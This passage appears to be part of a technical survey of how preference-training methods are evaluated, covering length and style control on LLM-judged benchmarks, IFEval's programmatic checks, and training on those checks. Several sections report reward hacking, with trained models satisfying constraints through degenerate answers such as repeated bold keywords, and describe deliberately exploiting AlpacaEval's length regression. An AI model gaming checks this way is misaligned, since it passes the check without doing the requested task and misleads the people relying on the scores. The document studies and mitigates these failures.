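The correction removes almost all of the variation for Mixtral and most of it for GPT-4 Turbo, but Claude 2.1 still gains 5 points when asked for detail. AdaDPO's lead over DPO on the same measure was 1.9 points, so a change in verbosity could produce a gap of that size even after correction.

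Length control also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The bootstrap p-value for the improvement was 0.07, so the evidence for it is suggestive but not strong.

The models that lost the most places on the leaderboard after the correction were open models trained on preferences. One was a Mistral model trained with DPO and scored on the best of 16 answers to each instruction. Its answers averaged 2,616 characters, and its score fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters, and its score rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. The correction almost eliminated the 19-point gap between the two models.

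Papers on training methods now often treat the corrected score as the main result. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) does so but also reports the raw win rate and average length, so readers can see the correction's effect. The correction raised the score for plain DPO on Llama 3 8B from 39.5% to 41.8% but lowered the score for DPO on Gemma 2 9B from 70.4% to 66.9%. Both models wrote about 1,900 characters on average, less than the baseline's 2,049, so average length alone is not enough to predict whether the correction will raise or lower a score. The Gemma model may have written more than the baseline on most instructions and much less on a few.

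### Style control

Formatting can also sway a judge. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control for the human votes in Chatbot Arena, and Li and colleagues later added it to Arena-Hard. It extends the Bradley–Terry model with one term for each style feature:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\Big(s_A-s_B+\sum_k c_k z_k\Big),\qquad z_k=\text{normalised}\Big(\frac{f_{k,A}-f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A}+f_{k,B}}\Big)$$

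The features $f_k$ are the length in tokens and the numbers of markdown headers, bold passages and lists, though Arena-Hard uses the density of markdown elements instead of their number. Dividing by the sum makes the differences proportional, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 before normalisation, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The fit estimates the strengths $s$ and the style coefficients $c_k$ together, and the leaderboard ranks models by strength alone.

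In the Chatbot Arena votes, the coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If normalising means giving each feature a standard deviation of one, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong opponent's wins 56% of the time, while the same advantage in bold text gives 50.5%. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, since heavily formatted answers also tend to be long. Controlling for markdown alone would therefore attribute some of the effect of length to formatting.

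Rankings changed a lot. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

On Arena-Hard, Li and colleagues tested style control by giving models different system prompts. These are the scores of Llama 3.1 70B:

| System prompt | Raw | Style-controlled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| As much detail as possible | 53.5 | 39.8 |
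| As much markdown as possible | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| No markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 |

With style control, asking a model for detail no longer raises its score. All three models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored highest with no special prompt. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can game the corrected scores through length or markdown, but a few fixed prompts are weak evidence for that, because a training run goes through far more variations than a person writing prompts.

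Style control appears to over-correct in the markdown row. Extra markdown barely changed the raw score but lowered the controlled score by almost 7 points. Style control uses the same coefficients for every model, so it deducts the average benefit of markdown even from a model that gained nothing from it. The content may instead have got worse, with the formatting making up for it in the raw score. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

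Because models share style coefficients, a style-controlled Arena-Hard score depends on which other models are in the fit, unlike a length-controlled AlpacaEval score. Two papers that fit different sets of models will get slightly different scores for the same answers.

Li and colleagues also compared Arena-Hard with style-controlled human votes on difficult prompts. Agreement was 94.4% without style control on Arena-Hard and 98.6% with it. People and the judge therefore rank models similarly when both rankings get the same correction. This doesn't show that the correction isolates quality, because a flaw in it would affect both rankings.

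### Comparing answers of the same length

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges don't reward length as such. The researchers split the quality a judge perceives into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure with conditional entropy, and it usually grows with length.

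One study tried to separate the effect of an answer's quality from the effect of how much information it contains, by comparing GPT-4's normal answers with altered ones it was prompted to produce. Answers that repeated the same text three times were longer but contained no extra information, and their win rate fell below 50%. Illogical, biased or toxic answers also lost, although they contained about as much information as the normal ones. Detailed answers beat normal answers, which beat concise ones. A prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic together raised GPT-4's raw AlpacaEval score from 50% to 70.2%.

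The AdapAlpaca benchmark replaces the single baseline answer to each instruction with five written by GPT-4, one in each 200-word range from 0 to 1,000 words. The judge compares each tested answer with the baseline answer in the same length range.

Hu and colleagues used this to check how much of DPO's benefit comes from length. They compared Tülu 2 models before and after DPO, which had made the answers 39% to 45% longer:

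| Model size | AlpacaEval before → after DPO | Gain | AdapAlpaca before → after DPO | Gain | Share of gain that survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | 3.60 → 8.33 | 4.73 | 5.84 → 9.04 | 3.20 | 68% |
| 13B | 4.35 → 10.82 | 6.47 | 8.07 → 13.17 | 5.10 | 79% |
| 70B | 7.34 → 15.67 | 8.33 | 10.94 → 17.90 | 6.96 | 84% |

Most of the gain remains, so DPO did improve these models at a given length. But the shares probably overstate how much remains. All the models score higher on AdapAlpaca, where the baseline answers are shorter and easier to beat, and a three-point gain means less when the starting score is higher. In log-odds, the scale AlpacaEval's regression uses, the remaining shares are 53%, 56% and 67%. By that measure, length accounts for between a third and almost half of DPO's apparent gain.

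The matching is also rough. A 210-word answer may be compared with a 390-word baseline answer, and Tülu 2's average answer before DPO was close to 200 words, at the edge of a range. The matching also relies on GPT-4 writing equally good answers at any length, but stretching a simple answer to 800 words may well make it worse.

### When length is part of quality

All of these corrections can remove the effect of real quality from a score along with the bias. A model that explains its reasoning may write more and also be right more often. LMSYS gives this example and warns that its analysis is observational. If a training method teaches a model to write longer answers only where the question calls for them, the judge will rightly prefer those answers, but the regression will attribute some of that preference to length.

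Human ratings make the objection stronger. Hu and colleagues asked people to compare GPT-4 Turbo's concise and detailed answers with its normal ones:

| Answers | Human win rate | Raw AlpacaEval | Length-controlled AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |

The raw score is much closer to what people preferred, and Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable. But the same model wrote all of these answers, so a measure meant to compare models should score them similarly, even if people prefer some of them. AdapAlpaca matched human ratings to within about a point, but in that comparison the human raters also saw answers of matched length.

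The raw win rate is the better guide to whether people will like a model's answers as they are, but the corrected score is more useful for judging whether a training method is worth using, since anyone can get longer answers by asking for them in the prompt.

The same problem arises when developers correct for length during training. Park and colleagues' R-DPO adds a length penalty, $\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)$, inside the logistic function of the DPO loss, where $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens. With $\alpha=0.01$, a winner that is 100 tokens longer than the loser starts with a loss of 0.313 instead of 0.693, so the model learns less from that pair. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that R-DPO overcorrected on MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences. It removed 77% to 89% of the extra length that DPO had added, but the model then favoured the shorter answer in the affected pairs. At 8 billion parameters,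 the judge ranked the training methods in order of answer length, so the paper could not separate its own method's lower score (6.1, compared with 6.5 for DPO) from the effect of shorter answers.

Developers may still accept a lower score in exchange for shorter answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) controlled length during DPO and gave up some performance for conciseness. It also found that later reinforcement learning went more smoothly when it started from the length-controlled model.

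Newer judges may need less correction. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and measured a verbosity bias of about 0.01 or less for all of them, but warns against generalising beyond that setup. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used 50 pairs in which the longer answer added elaboration but no new facts. Three of its five judges still tended to prefer the longer answer, while Claude slightly preferred the shorter one. Changing the judge could therefore change the ranking of two training methods that differ in verbosity. AlpacaEval's regression partly adjusts for such differences between judges, because it re-estimates $\phi$ from each set of verdicts, and the estimate will be small if length doesn't affect the judge's verdicts.

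### Features the corrections leave out

Length control does not correct for formatting. Zhang and colleagues took answers that contained a feature such as bold text, removed only that feature, and showed GPT-4 Turbo both versions. It chose the version with bold text in 89.5% of 200 pairs, with links in 87.3%, with emoji in 86.8%, and with a list in 75.8%.

Reward models easily learn to prefer lists and bold text. When Zhang and colleagues removed all examples with lists from a reward model's training data, it preferred the version with a list 51% of the time. Adding biased examples amounting to 0.7% of the data raised this to 77.5%. DPO with these reward models made Llama 3 8B use more bold text and lists, even when the reward model's training data had contained neither. A length-controlled win rate would count any advantage from this formatting as quality.

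Style control covers bold text and lists but not emoji or tone. Arena's *Sentiment Control* adds both to the Chatbot Arena regression, with Gemini 2.0 Flash rating each answer's tone from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. More features could be added, but the effect of each would have to be estimated, and an estimate from one task may not fit another. In August 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) announced that the search leaderboard would return to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model because style had different effects there.

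Confidence is harder to measure than formatting features such as headers. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning on UltraFeedback prompts, with and without a length penalty. The penalty shortened answers as intended, but it also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring confidence, flattery and correctness alongside length, because a win rate cannot show whether training has removed a bias or replaced it with another. None of the 30 papers they surveyed reported enough to tell which had happened. Judges can also prefer a polished wrong answer to a plain correct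 one, which correcting for length or markdown does not fix.

### Exploiting the regression

Someone who knows the formula can exploit it. Dubois and colleagues truncated GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The truncated answers lost, so the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%.

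The developers responded by adding a penalty on large values of $\phi$, so that poor results are attributed to the model term first. This reduced the manipulated score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw score, and hardly changed the scores of ordinary models. A simpler method, which calculates win rates separately for longer and shorter answers and then averages them, did much worse, and the attack raised the score by 40.8 points.

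This attack would be obvious in a published set of answers, or in a table that reports average length and the raw win rate. A milder version could arise unintentionally. If a model gives short answers when it doesn't know something and full answers when it does, its losses will also tend to be on short answers, and the correction will probably score it too high. Tuning a method for the length-controlled score could gradually produce this pattern, which is a reason to look at win rates separately for short and long answers. Other attacks, such as a fixed text that wins whatever the instruction, don't need the length term.

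## Checking instructions by program: IFEval, and training on its checks

IFEval uses short programs to test whether an answer meets the constraints in its prompt, such as a word limit, so its scores need no correction for a judge's biases. Developers can also use these programs to compute rewards in training. Models trained that way score higher on IFEval but also tend to write worse answers, which IFEval cannot detect.

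### The constraints and the prompts

Zhou and colleagues wrote checking programs for 25 types of constraint, in nine groups:

| Group | Types | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keywords | 4 | Use a given word a set number of times |
| Language | 1 | Write the whole answer in a given language |
| Length | 4 | Use at least, around or at most N words |
| Detectable content | 2 | Add a postscript |
| Detectable format | 6 | Use exactly N bullet points |
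| Combination | 2 | Repeat the request before answering |
| Change of case | 3 | Use lowercase letters only |
| Start and end | 2 | Finish with an exact phrase |
| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

IFEval's creators attached one to three random constraints to each base request. They used a language model to find and remove illogical combinations, then to rephrase the remaining prompts so that the same constraint appears in different words. They then checked and edited every prompt by hand, which left 541 prompts. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) counts 834 constraints in them, or about 1.5 per prompt.

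### Strict and loose checking

The strict check tests the answer exactly as the model wrote it, so it can fail an answer for a trivial reason. For example, if a prompt asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the answer fails because it ends with the asterisks that mark bold text.

The loose check also tests versions of the answer with the asterisks removed, the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:") deleted, the last line deleted, or any combination of these edits. With the original, that makes $2^3 = 8$ versions. The answer passes if any version passes, so the loose score is never lower than the strict one.

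The loose check wrongly passes some answers. Suppose the limit is 100 words and the model writes 108, ten of them in the first line. The strict check fails the answer, but the loose check deletes the first line, counts 98 words and passes it. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

### Two ways to count

Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model meets every constraint. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all constraints that it meets. Here is an example with three prompts:

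| Prompt | Constraints | Met | All met? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| B | 1 | 0 | No |
| C | 3 | 2 | No |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 1 of 3 |

Prompt-level accuracy is 1/3 = 33.3%, and instruction-level accuracy is 4/6 = 66.7%. Instruction-level accuracy is usually higher, but not always. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) gives a counterexample with two prompts. The model meets the only constraint in one and misses all three in the other, so its prompt-level accuracy is 1/2 and its instruction-level accuracy is 1/4.

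The two numbers can also suggest different sizes of improvement. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* reports that a new training method raised strict prompt-level accuracy by 2.22 points and instruction-level accuracy by 0.96. The new model passed 12 more prompts but satisfied only 8 more constraints, so the prompts it failed must contain more failed constraints on average.

Strict or loose checking and two ways of counting make four scores. For GPT-4 in November 2023, Zhou and colleagues measured:

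| | Strict | Loose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By prompt | 76.9 | 79.3 |
| By instruction | 83.6 | 85.4 |

Papers differ in which of the four IFEval accuracy scores they report. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* averages all four, which would give GPT-4 a score of 81.3. Lambert and colleagues say they use prompt-level loose accuracy for Tülu 3, but their main results table labels it strict. When a paper reports only an "IFEval score", its number could differ by more than eight points from another paper's for the same answers.

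### Preference methods on IFEval

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, scored seven preference-optimisation methods on both AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval. SimPER, their own method, raises the average per-token probability of the winning answer (a geometric mean) and lowers that of the losing one, with no $\beta$ or margin to tune. SLiC, IPO and CPO are other relatives of DPO. These are the results for two base models, with SFT followed by preference training on UltraFeedback:

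| Method | Mistral 7B: AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Mistral 7B: IFEval | Llama 3 8B: AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Llama 3 8B: IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 15.1 | 10.5 | 18.2 | 33.6 |
| SLiC | 10.9 | 12.5 | 12.3 | 32.4 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 11.5 | 14.4 | 31.5 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 12.0 | 14.2 | 37.1 |
| CPO | 9.8 | 13.3 | 10.8 | 38.6 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 10.6 | 22.0 | 37.6 |
| SimPER | 22.4 | 15.8 | 25.2 | 41.8 |

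SimPER comes first in every column, but the six older methods rank differently across benchmarks. CPO has the lowest win rate on both models and the second-highest IFEval score. On Mistral, the six methods' IFEval order is almost the reverse of their AlpacaEval 2 order, with a rank correlation of −0.89. Their IFEval scores span less than three points, so part of that order may be due to chance. On Llama 3, the scores span seven points, and the correlation is still slightly negative, at −0.14.

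The two scores can diverge because a judge compares whole answers, while IFEval checks only the constraints. A judge may prefer a rich 130-word answer even if the prompt asked for at most 100 words, so preference training that encourages fuller answers can raise the win rate while making the model break more length limits. On IFEval, a model can satisfy "use no commas" or "write fewer than 200 words" with nonsense.

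A low IFEval score may not show any ability to follow instructions. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that IFEval can overestimate this ability because it doesn't check meaning, and cites a leaderboard score of 19.7 for GPT-2, a 2019 model that OpenAI never trained to follow instructions. That is higher than any Mistral score in the table, although the settings may have differed.

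The choice of training data can also affect IFEval scores differently from other scores. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, training on the selected subsets that gave lower IFEval scores than the full dataset still helped on tests of knowledge and answer quality. The paper suggests that following constraints depends more on how much the data covers.

### From test to reward

A program that grades test answers can also grade answers during training. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues created 14,973 prompts by adding constraints of IFEval's types to random instructions from the previous Tülu model's SFT data. They mixed these with about the same number of mathematics problems and used the mixture for the model's RLVR stage.

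An answer earns 10 points if it passes its prompt's check and 0 if it fails. An unfinished answer gets a 10-point penalty. PPO trains the model on these rewards, with the DPO model as the reference for the KL penalty.

RLVR raised the 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score from 81.1 to 82.4, a gain of about seven prompts, and the 70-billion-parameter model's from 82.6 to 83.2. The DPO stage had raised the smaller model's score much more, from 72.8 after SFT to 81.1. That stage also trained the model to follow constraints, since the losing answer in some preference pairs was written for an altered version of the prompt and so missed part of the original request. Lambert and colleagues chose the final 8-billion-parameter checkpoint partly for its IFEval score. Some runs reached 84.8, but those models tended to do worse on other tests.

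The training prompts differ from the test prompts, but the model practises the same types of constraint that the test contains. A search for copied text doesn't detect this practice. *Self-play with Execution Feedback* (2024) found no word sequences shared between its training data and IFEval and treated that result as sufficient, but a model could still have practised "use at most N words" thousands of times attached to other requests.

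### Constraints that the model has not practised

Lambert and colleagues tested for this with IFEval-OOD, a set of 52 new constraint types that they kept out of development. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 24.3 on it and the 70-billion-parameter model scored 27.8, while both scored over 80 on IFEval. Other models showed a similar gap. The team concluded that models generally overfit to IFEval.

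The gap alone is weak evidence, because the new constraints are harder. One, for example, requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. Lambert and colleagues found stronger evidence by removing from the SFT data a group of synthetic examples that included many constraint prompts. The IFEval score dropped from 72.8 to 53.6, while the IFEval-OOD score barely changed, from 17.6 to 18.0. Those examples had taught the model to follow IFEval's constraints but apparently had not helped it follow others.

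*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger test called IFBench. It has 300 prompts and 58 constraint types, none of them in IFEval. The requests come from unreleased chatbot conversations, and people checked that each constraint made sense with its request. In July 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench, while some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval.

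They then tried broader training, which they call IF-RLVR. It uses IFEval's 25 constraint types with a wider range of values, plus 29 new types called IFTrain, which don't overlap with IFBench's. A prompt can have five or six constraints, more than either test uses, because this worked better than training on fewer. Instead of PPO they used GRPO, which samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

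| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| After DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| After DPO and Tülu 3's own RLVR | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| After DPO and IF-RLVR | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| After DPO and IF-RLVR with a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

IF-RLVR added 19 points on IFBench to the DPO model. The largest gain was on constraints about individual words, from 7.0 to 48.1.

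Pyatkin and colleagues also compared DPO with GRPO on the same prompts, using the checking programs to choose the preferred and rejected answers for DPO. When both methods started from a model already trained with DPO, GRPO scored 89.7 on IFEval and DPO scored 79.7. On IFBench, they scored 30.6 and 29.3. GRPO's large advantage on familiar constraints almost disappeared on new ones, so comparing the methods only on IFEval would greatly overstate the difference.

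DPO was also at a disadvantage, because it needs at least one answer that meets every constraint. The five models that supplied answers produced such an answer on only 6% to 26% of the prompts, mostly those with few constraints.

### What happens to the answers

IF-RLVR lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 33.5 to 21.3, a loss of more than half of what DPO had gained. GPT-4.1, given the request without the constraints, also rated the trained model's answers lower than the original model's.

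Pyatkin and colleagues give an extreme example. The model must work out how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. Its response must also contain at least 972 words, some highlighted text and several unrelated keywords, including "interview" five times. The model doesn't attempt the problem and just repeats the keywords in bold.

To fix this, they added a reward model. An answer that passes the checks gets an extra point if the reward model also scores it above a threshold, and loses half a point otherwise. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell back to 30, only 4.5 points above the DPO model's. Much of the gain on unseen constraints may therefore have depended on the model neglecting the request itself.

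*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trade-off in current frontier models. Three LLM judges rated how well each model answered the IFBench requests, and models that met more constraints tended to get lower ratings. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request scored 9.33 out of 10 for quality. When the request also required the answer to contain exactly five numbers, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the check but scored 2.00. Artificial Analysis, a widely used independent tester, measures instruction following with IFBench's constraint score alone.

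Yoon and colleagues also compared three Olmo 3 models before and after RLVR. All three met more constraints afterwards but got lower quality ratings, although their training also covered other tasks. When the researchers ran IF-RLVR themselves on five model configurations, the average constraint score rose from 27.0 to 44.9 and the quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

Some loss of quality is unavoidable. A recipe that never repeats a word will be worse, however good the writer. But the constraints can't explain the whole decline. The model's quality rating also fell by 1.26 points on prompts whose constraints it had met before training, so it had been able to satisfy the same constraints with better answers.

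Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, observed the decline while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on IFTrain and tracking its answers to held-out prompts. After 180 steps, the reward had reached its maximum and the median answer had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. After 390 steps, the median was 18 words, and some training answers consisted of empty section headers or one phrase repeated many times. Average answer length is easy to compute, and here it would have revealed the problem well before anyone read the answers.

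### Rewarding the answer as well as the constraint

Yoon and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule. For a request $x$ with constraints $c$, the best answer $y$ maximises

$$\log p(c\mid x,y)+\log p(y\mid x).$$

The first term is high if the answer meets the constraints, which the checking program rewards. The second is high if the answer would be a likely response to the request alone. IF-RLVR doesn't reward the second term, so the model can let it fall without losing reward.

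Simply adding a reward for likely text made the answers worse. On a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, average answer length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens and the quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91, because repetitive text is very predictable and so earned a high reward.

Their method, CALIF, rewards likelihood only within a range. Before training, the model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without. CALIF then calculates how likely each answer is, per token, as a response to the request alone. The constrained answer sets the lower bound and the unconstrained one the upper bound. Suppose these are −1.8 and −1.2, and a new answer meets two of three constraints, which earns 0.67 from the checking program:

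| Average log-probability of the new answer | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| −6.0 (unlike a normal reply to the request) | 0.67 |
| −1.5 (within the range) | 0.67 + 0.10 = 0.77 |
| −0.7 (suspiciously predictable) | 0 |

Across the five configurations, CALIF raised the constraint score from 27.0 to 34.6 and kept the quality rating at 4.59. Its gain in constraints was less than half of IF-RLVR's. A stronger KL penalty worked less well than CALIF. On the small Qwen3 model, a penalty strong enough to preserve quality raised the constraint score only from 22.2 to 23.0, while CALIF raised it to 28.8.

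Goldstein and colleagues changed the training task instead. Their model must write a document from an outline, with constraints on particular sections, and an LLM judge checks whether each section has the required content. A document that satisfies only the formatting constraints earns almost nothing. These are the changes in score, in points, after training the Qwen2.5 model on each dataset:

| Test | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
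| --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | +5.2 | +1.1 |
| IFBench | +16.0 | +0.8 |
| LIFT-Bench (the same kind of task as LIFT-Train) | +2.8 | +39.9 |
| AdvancedIF | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| ComplexBench | −0.8 | +0.3 |

AdvancedIF and ComplexBench use human-written instructions and check requirements beyond form. LIFT-Train avoided the losses on these benchmarks, but its gains were tiny outside the task it trains on. It looks like a safer reward rather than a better way to teach instruction following in general.

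### Rewording the test

A model might also have learned IFEval's wording. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, wrote nine variants of each prompt. Three rephrase it, three add an irrelevant constraint, and three change a detail, such as "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A model gets credit for a prompt only if it passes the original and all nine variants.

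GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the original prompts and 78.4% on this measure. The smallest model they tested, Qwen3-0.6B, fell from 58.0% to 22.2%, a relative drop of 61.8%. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* cites the 61.8% drop as the effect of reformulating the prompts, but most models would drop sharply even if the variants were no harder. A model that had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each version would pass all ten only 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that because its failures cluster on the same prompts.

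The measure still provides information about reliability. Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th among the open models on the original prompts, but 7th when models had to pass all ten versions of each prompt. Small changes in a number can also matter, as when Qwen3-8B passed many prompts with a limit of "at most 600" words but failed them when the limit was 610.

Comparing scores on original and reworded prompts is a better way to measure the effect of wording. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) rewrote the prompts to separate the task from the constraints, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score barely changed, from 74.4 to 73.5. At least for this model, memorised wording doesn't explain much of the score.

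Dong and colleagues also found flawed or ambiguous prompts in the original IFEval and corrected them before testing. GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the corrected prompts, so it failed only about 22 of the 541. IFEval is therefore nearly useless for separating the best models, but it can still show differences between training methods on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Does the training teach a real skill?

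People ask chatbots for word limits, fixed phrases and particular formats, so a model that has practised these may have learned something useful. Results on IFBench partly support this view. IF-RLVR nearly doubled Tülu 3's score on IFBench without using any of the benchmark's 58 constraint types in training.

How well the skill transfers depends on what developers leave out of training. In one experiment, Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model on values different from the test's, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences instead of 1 to 20. It scored lower on IFEval than a model trained on the test's range, while a model trained on a wider range did about as well or better. In another experiment, they left out whole groups of constraints. Omitting length or keyword constraints hurt the IFEval score most, while omitting case or formatting constraints made almost no difference.

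Researchers disagree about whether IFBench still counts as a held-out test for models trained on IFTrain. Pyatkin and colleagues treat it as held-out because no constraint type appears in both sets, while Goldstein and colleagues do not, because they consider IFTrain designed to mimic the constraints in IFBench. The same team wrote both sets, and both mostly ask for things like counting, copying and formatting, so a good IFBench score after training on IFTrain is evidence of skill at those tasks rather than at following instructions generally.

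Yoon and colleagues used three harder tests with broader requirements, which gave nine measures for each of five configurations. IF-RLVR improved 14 of the 45 results, while CALIF improved 40. IF-RLVR did better with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reasons before answering, improving six of its nine measures. Reasoning may help a model satisfy the constraints and the request together.

The reward can come from language models instead of IFEval's programs. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), one language model wrote a checklist for each training prompt and another graded answers against it. Training a 7-billion-parameter model this way substantially raised its IFEval score and added 2.0 to 2.6 points on a set of 500 mathematics problems, although the training contained no mathematics. Gains on both are better evidence for a general skill than a gain on IFEval alone, but the mathematics gains are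 small.

A developer can also build a private test from constraints that users have asked for. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes how one company did this. A language model extracted constraints from real requests, and a pipeline wrote and tested a checking program for each. The pipeline kept about a third of the requests, which gave 1,000 prompts with about 1,800 checks, many of which test fields and values in JSON output. These checks fit the company's needs better than a constraint such as a ban on commas, but they cover only the constraints, so a person or an LLM judge has to assess the rest of the answer.

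## Setting up a fair comparison between training methods

A model's benchmark score depends on the training method, but also on the starting model, the preference data and the training settings, which often matter more. To compare two methods fairly, researchers have to keep everything else the same and tune both equally well. Many papers do this by copying the experimental setup from the SimPO paper.

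### The experiment most papers copy

Meng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each in two setups. In the base setup, they fine-tuned the base model on UltraChat, a set of about 200,000 chatbot conversations, and then trained it on UltraFeedback's preference pairs. Both datasets are public, so others can repeat every step.

In the instruct setup, the researchers started from chat models released by Mistral and Meta, whose training is partly secret. Other models had written UltraFeedback's answers, so the researchers made new pairs of answers that better matched what each starting model would write. The model answered each UltraFeedback prompt five times, and a reward model called PairRM scored the answers. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the winner and loser of each pair.

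Every method started from the same checkpoint and made one pass over the data. For each method, the researchers tried four learning rates (the size of each training step) and several values of the method's own settings, such as DPO's $\beta$. They used the same sampling temperature for every method within a setup. For Llama 3, they chose the temperature by testing five values with DPO, so the choice may have favoured DPO.

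These are some of the results, with the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate first and the Arena-Hard score second:

| Method | Mistral 7B base | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B base | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference training | 8.4 / 1.3 | 17.1 / 12.6 | 6.2 / 3.3 | 26.0 / 22.3 |
| DPO | 15.1 / 10.4 | 26.8 / 16.3 | 18.2 / 15.9 | 40.3 / 32.6 |
| IPO | 11.8 / 7.5 | 20.3 / 16.2 | 14.4 / 17.8 | 35.6 / 30.5 |
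| KTO | 13.1 / 5.6 | 24.5 / 17.9 | 14.2 / 12.5 | 33.1 / 26.4 |
| ORPO | 14.7 / 7.0 | 24.5 / 20.8 | 12.2 / 10.8 | 28.5 / 25.8 |
| SimPO | 21.5 / 16.6 | 32.1 / 21.0 | 22.0 / 23.4 | 44.7 / 33.8 |

The judge was gpt-4-1106-preview, which OpenAI has since retired, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest. SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 1.2 to 7.5 on Arena-Hard. IPO, KTO and ORPO all did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in every setup, though each beat it on Arena-Hard in at least one. MT-Bench barely distinguished the methods. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, all nine scored between 6.7 and 7.0 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and the starting model scored 6.9.

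### What to hold fixed

All methods have to start from the same checkpoint, even those designed to start elsewhere. ORPO needs no separate SFT stage, but Meng and colleagues started it from the same SFT checkpoint as the other methods. It also scored better this way than when it started from the base model.

The preference data can matter more than the method. When Meng and colleagues switched from PairRM to a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, to choose the preference pairs for Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 40.3% to 48.2% and SimPO's rose from 44.7% to 53.7%. Both gains are larger than SimPO's lead over DPO. The methods came closer together on other measures. DPO and SimPO had the same raw win rate, 47.5%, and IPO scored 36.6 on Arena-Hard, compared with 36.5 for SimPO and 35.2 for DPO. If a paper introduces a new method together with better data, the total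 gain is therefore weak evidence of how good the method is.

Extra compute can also make a comparison unfair when one method trains for longer. In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) train a model with DPO or SimPO, then go back to the starting model and train it with DPO, using the first trained model as the reference. This takes two training runs, so they also gave plain DPO a second pass over the data. On Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the second pass lowered DPO's score from 36.3 to 35.2, while Pre-DPO scored 39.3, so longer training alone doesn't explain Pre-DPO's gain.

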